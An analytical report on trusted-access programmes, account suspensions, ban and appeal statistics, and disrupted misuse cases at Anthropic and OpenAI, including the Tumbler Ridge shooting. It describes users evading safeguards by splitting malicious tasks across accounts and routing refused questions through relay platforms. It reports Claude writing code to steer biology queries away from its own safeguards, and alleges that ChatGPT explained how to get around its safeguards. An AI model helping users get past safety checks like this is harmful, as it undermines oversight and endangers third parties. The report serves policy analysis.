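Users still face obstacles after joining one programme. OpenAI approves a particular person or service for a particular project, model and product, so a consultant who starts a second project may need another approval. Daybreak Red requires more than identity verification, and users of the specialist GPT-6 Cyber model must also list the internet addresses they will connect from. Volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time may not bother with these steps, though a large security company can assign someone to handle them.

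A more basic limitation of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is that defenders who joined in September got looser rules on Opus and Sonnet but were still waiting for access to the Mythos-class models. Under OpenAI's programme, a Codex user who verified their identity in February was supposed to get GPT-5.3-Codex back. The two programmes therefore offered quite different things in September, although in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's and applied for Anthropic's, describes them as similar.

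Claude Security partly fills this gap. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a powerful model is much less risky if users receive only a finished product, such as a list of flaws and fixes, and can't give the model instructions. That might be enough for a hospital's software team, but a penetration tester has to show that an attack works, which a list of flaws and fixes can't do.

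Biologists had fewer options. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a special plan for heads of university and nonprofit laboratories, and credits of up to $50,000 per project that any researcher can apply for. But biologists and chemists can spend the credits only on Opus models for now. Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations in September, so a vaccine developer in Europe could pass every reasonable check of identity and training and still be unable to use it.

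## Account suspension: criteria, numbers and known cases

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Outsiders know the details of only a few of these bans. The other evidence on suspension is a few totals for bans and appeals, and AI companies' published rules, which leave the companies a lot of discretion.

### OpenAI's two seven-day periods

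OpenAI has one procedure for API customers whose users ask risky questions about biology or chemistry, and another for cybersecurity. Both include a seven-day period, but for different purposes.

In biology cases, a customer has about seven days after a warning email to fix the problem before losing access to GPT-5. OpenAI gives no date for restoring access.

In cybersecurity, the suspension lasts seven days. OpenAI may cut off a customer's access when suspicious activity passes a threshold, then review the activity during the suspension. A security company may therefore learn of the problem when its product stops working, whereas a company that teaches biology online may have a week to find the student who triggered the flags.

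OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds in either case. Publishing them would help attackers stay just below the limit, but without them a legitimate customer can't tell how close it is to losing access.

Safety identifiers are codes that a company creates for its individual users. If a tutoring company with 5,000 students sends them to OpenAI, OpenAI can block a student whose use is flagged without cutting off the rest. OpenAI advises companies to make the codes by scrambling email addresses or customer numbers, so that they don't reveal who the users are.

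OpenAI can therefore recognise a student only as well as the tutoring company can. A blocked student who signs up again with another email address may get a new code. OpenAI tells customers to prevent this, and warns that the whole organisation can still lose access after repeated violations. The codes also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs. If the company offers text and voice tutoring but sends codes only with the text, a student blocked from text tutoring could continue with voice.

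OpenAI can't unblock identifiers, so the tutoring company would presumably have to give a wrongly blocked student a new code, but a real attacker could also regain access with a new code.

OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious cybersecurity requests from customers whose requests it has agreed not to store, presumably because it has less history to review later.

### What Anthropic bans people for

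Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists three grounds for a ban: repeatedly violating its usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaking its terms of service. The location rule applies regardless of what the user asks.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets a low standard of proof for acting against an account. The company can warn, slow down, limit, suspend or ban a user it suspects may have broken the rules. Under the policy, though, a blocked answer doesn't by itself indicate a violation. It is less clear whether a virologist's blocked questions will count against them once Anthropic adds account trust signals to its safeguards.

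Anthropic's policy treats evasion as an offence in its own right. It forbids unauthorised jailbreaking, reselling access, paying with stolen cards and spreading malicious work across several accounts. A banned user may not return under another account, and nobody else may lend them one. These rules help Anthropic because it can often prove that someone hid their location or identity even when it can't prove what they intended.

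This table compares Anthropic's rules with OpenAI's biology and cybersecurity checks for API customers.

| | OpenAI's API checks | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Risky biology or chemistry requests, suspicious cybersecurity activity | Anything the usage policy forbids, from malware to fake reviews |
| Pattern | Repeated high-risk requests, or activity above a threshold | Repeated violations, or malicious work spread over several accounts |
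| Identity | Safety identifiers and trusted access | Verification programmes and links to banned accounts |
| Location | Not part of these checks | An unsupported location is enough for a ban |
| Appeal | Through customer support | A form that users reach by logging in to the banned account |

A user's location is much easier to check than their intent, but it is weak evidence that they are dangerous. Most people in unsupported countries who want to use Claude probably want help with the same things as everyone else.

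Anthropic also pauses whole organisations for "unusual activity". Members whose own accounts are in good standing can request a review. Individual users banned under the usage policy can still log in to delete their account or export their data, though Anthropic may restrict what they export.

### The rule against abusing Claude

A new version of Anthropic's Usage Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. For example, Anthropic combined its rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites into one section after state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run such accounts and sites.

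The new version also forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) links the rule to the company's work on whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. The rule targets extreme, repeated cruelty with no discernible purpose. It doesn't cover ordinary frustration or research on models, so it is unlikely to affect a programmer who swears at Claude over a broken program.

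The main sanction is that Claude may end the conversation. But the policy's general penalties apply to every rule, so Anthropic could also suspend or ban someone for this kind of abuse.

### Why 42,000 reversals don't mean 42,000 mistakes

Anthropic publishes totals for bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months. The table combines the latest figures with earlier ones from its *Platform Security* (2025) and *System Trust and Reporting* (2025).

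| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals as a share of appeals | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | About 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

The January 2026 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. Anthropic doesn't explain the increase. It could reflect more users, stricter enforcement, or more of the fake accounts that resellers create in bulk.

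The lowest estimate of the error rate is 0.37%, but this would be correct only if every wrongly banned user appealed and reviewers always made the right decision. There was only about one appeal for every 29 bans, and someone who loses a free account by mistake may switch to ChatGPT instead of appealing. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal or restore an account that deserved its ban.

If a third of wrongly banned users appealed and reviewers reversed two-thirds of those appealed bans, the 42,000 reversals would imply 189,000 wrongful bans, or 1.7% of all bans. If only a tenth appealed, the figure would be 630,000, or 5.5%.

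Applying the 10.6% success rate among appeals to all 11.4 million bans would give about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That estimate is probably too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

The totals are also for accounts, not people. If 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to resellers and Anthropic was right to ban all of them, the 42,000 reversals would all come from the other 1.4 million bans. Anthropic would then have reversed 3% of its bans on ordinary users, not counting any wrongly banned users who never appealed.

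The rise in successful appeals from about 3% to 11% is hard to interpret, because Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become better at correcting them. Speed matters too, since a user whose ban is reversed after a month has still lost a month of access. Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than normal.

Anthropic could estimate the error rate directly by taking a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, and having new reviewers judge them without seeing the original decision. A sample of 2,000 would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 4%. The company would also need to report results by type of violation, because accurate spam bans could keep the overall error rate low even if a large share of biology bans were wrong.

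### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some suspended users a right to an explanation and an appeal. Under Article 17, a hosting service (one that stores information for its users) must give specific reasons if it suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms. Articles 20 and 21 add duties for online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public. Except for small companies, platforms must let users complain for free for at least six months after the suspension, and they can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body.

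A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't clearly fit these categories. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the law, but its overview doesn't list them. A European user banned for something they published through Claude may therefore have stronger rights than one banned for something they asked in private. Both can use Anthropic's own appeal form.

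### Cases that look innocent one request at a time

In September 2026, Anthropic published dozens of pages of case studies on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. Several of the cases show why a company might need to judge an account as a whole.

In one case, a Chinese app studio used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Any single conversation looked like ordinary role-play. The apps defrauded users by promising that everyone on them was human and charging users to send more messages.

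In another case, a Russian buyer asked Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes. Each request was routine, but the same person had Claude write briefings for their boss that openly described how to evade European trade controls. An Iranian user divided malware development among free accounts in 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but did less well when the user split the work into tasks that looked like ordinary web development.

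Banning the account deals with all of this at once, including the parts that look harmless.

### The scientists whose intent nobody established

Anthropic's five biology cases are much harder to judge. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The project would have altered how the virus spreads and escapes the immune system. Such work can support vaccine development, but the applicant planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further.

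It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform hid where its traffic came from and sent a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic also banned a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. In a third case, a reseller's customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifier allowed this because the project focused on weakening the virus. The last two cases involved venoms and toxins that the researchers mostly described as possible medicines. The classifier let most of that work through because it is designed to target known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

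Anthropic could read many of the conversations, so it has strong evidence of what these people asked but weak evidence of why, and it says it is not claiming that they intended harm. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, which protects the scientists but prevents anyone else from checking its judgement.

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* attributes the bans to sensitive research combined with concealment. Hiding a location is poor evidence of bad intent, because a scientist in an unsupported country can't use Claude without hiding where they are. It is more suspicious to hide the subject of the research, as one researcher did by telling Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports. Even that could have an innocent explanation, such as fear that a rival would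 copy the work.

Anthropic's formal reason for banning the researchers in the last two cases was that they had evaded its regional restrictions. This meant it did not have to judge their intent, but the same rule would also justify banning people whose work is plainly harmless. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

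Anthropic concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only through trusted access. Trusted access might help a vaccine researcher in a country Anthropic serves, but it wouldn't help one in an unsupported country, who couldn't apply honestly.

### Whether a ban keeps anyone out

The usual objection to bans is that people come back with new accounts or move to models they can run themselves. The chikungunya case supports both parts. After Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, the operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through new subscriptions under fresh identities. The operator also changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed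 if such a question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer presented it as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Other users had already built tools that work without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on local models, so the ban stopped its further development but not its use. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software had built a simulation toolkit that works offline.

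Supporters of bans can reply that delay and the loss of the best models still matter. Suppose a banned group needs three days to get new accounts. If the company takes three weeks to detect those accounts, the group loses three days out of every 24, or about 13% of its time. Detecting them after one day raises the loss to three days out of every four, or 75%. Bans could therefore be very effective against people who return, but only if the company recognises them quickly.

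The bird flu case gives some evidence that losing access to the best models limits the help a risky user gets. Classifiers on the stronger models confined the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic estimates that most of the help those two models gave was clerical. The researcher kept working for weeks, though, so the case supports restricting access to strong models more than it supports bans. The evidence also comes from Anthropic's assessment of its own safeguards.

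A ban can also cut the company off from information about the user. Anthropic learned more about the chikungunya project from the operator's activity after the first bans, including signs that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal. If the operator had moved everything to a model on their own computers, Anthropic would have seen none of this. But a company that leaves a dangerous user's account open to watch them may continue to help them.

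Suspending an account to stop someone from using a stolen API key also cuts off the customer it was stolen from. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Similar problems arise when a company bans several accounts together. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but eight of the nine had done only ordinary freelance work. In weapons cases like this one, Anthropic bans every account it can link to the group. This makes sense if one team controls all the accounts, because the team could otherwise move the drone project to another one. If the link is wrong, someone who only shares an internet connection with the team could lose their account.

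These case reports can't show how often bans work. Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found, which leaves out any attackers it never noticed. It also can't see what banned users do next unless they return and it recognises them. The chikungunya operator who came back within days may be typical or may have been unusually determined.

Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the reported misuse involved Fable or Mythos models. Their stronger safeguards may have kept attackers away, and any attackers who did use those models may have been better at avoiding detection.

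### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it for breaking the company's usage policy. In February 2026, the account's owner shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The victims were the owner's mother and half-brother, five students and a teacher.

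OpenAI had considered telling the police in 2025. After the shooting, its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's system for detecting banned users who return missed the shooter's second account, which the company found only after the shooter's name became public.

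The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) summarises a Mother Jones report on the shooter's two accounts. According to the report, OpenAI closed the first after the user asked about mass-killing scenarios at a real shopping mall. On the second, ChatGPT allegedly explained how to get around its own safeguards and gave tactical advice. Mother Jones didn't disclose its sources, and OpenAI hadn't responded to requests for comment. If the report is accurate, banning the account OpenAI knew about didn't stop the user from getting help from ChatGPT.

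The shooter needed only a second account to return, not a rival company's model or special technical skill. This is a more basic failure than the one in the chikungunya case, where the operator had a network of resellers and false identities.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about who decided not to call the police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that victims and witnesses allege in lawsuits that the company's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty complaints filed on 2 September also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved, and denied that public relations played any part.

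*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm representing the victims, cites reporting that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson and OpenAI both have a strong interest in how a court sees these events, but they agree that people at OpenAI examined the account months before the shooting and that the company didn't report it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not doing so.

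A report to the police might not have prevented the shooting. The police would have had eight months to act, but it is unclear whether the conversations would have given them grounds to do so.

### When to tell the police

The main argument for reporting is that a ban only removes someone from one company's service. It does not protect the people they may be planning to attack, and the company may be the only one that knows about the plan.

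The main arguments against frequent reports to police are privacy and false alarms. Edelson relays OpenAI's statement that a young person could find an unannounced police visit distressing. A mistaken visit could do far more harm than a mistaken ban, especially to someone who had described violent thoughts because they wanted help.

As an invented example, suppose reviewers see 20,000 accounts with violent conversations in a year, and 20 of the users are planning an attack. A strict rule might report 50 accounts, including five of the attackers. A looser rule might report 2,000 accounts, including 15 attackers. The looser rule would identify ten more attackers, but would also report 1,940 more people who were not planning an attack. The looser rule would be much easier to justify if the police began by checking their own records than if they sent armed officers to every address.

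OpenAI has since loosened its rule. A user no longer has to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack before the company will report them. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the June 2025 account under the new rule. She also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Her letter gives no estimate of how many harmless users the new rule will affect.

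Companies already report child sexual abuse material routinely. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US centre that collects them, in the first half of 2026. About 84% came from matching files against known abuse material. Such a match leaves little doubt, whereas a conversation about a shooting could be part of a novel, an angry outburst or a real plan.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. They must do so even if they can't establish that the threat is imminent, so in this respect the law is stricter than OpenAI's old rule. It wouldn't have applied to a case in Canada, and it is uncertain whether it applies to private chatbot conversations, for the same reasons as with the right to an explanation.

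Canada's government introduced its own bill, C-34, on 10 June 2026. It would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (Global News, 2026) adds that the bill includes crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. These protocols could be anything from showing a helpline number to calling the police.

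After the Mother Jones report, Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn. Karadeglija (2026) wrote in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that companies shouldn't regulate themselves in such cases, because the only people who examine their safety systems also profit from them.

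The courts may be the first to decide whether AI companies must report banned users to the authorities. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued OpenAI in September for failing to notify the authorities. If the province wins, AI companies may start reporting many more of the users they ban, including some who were only writing fiction.
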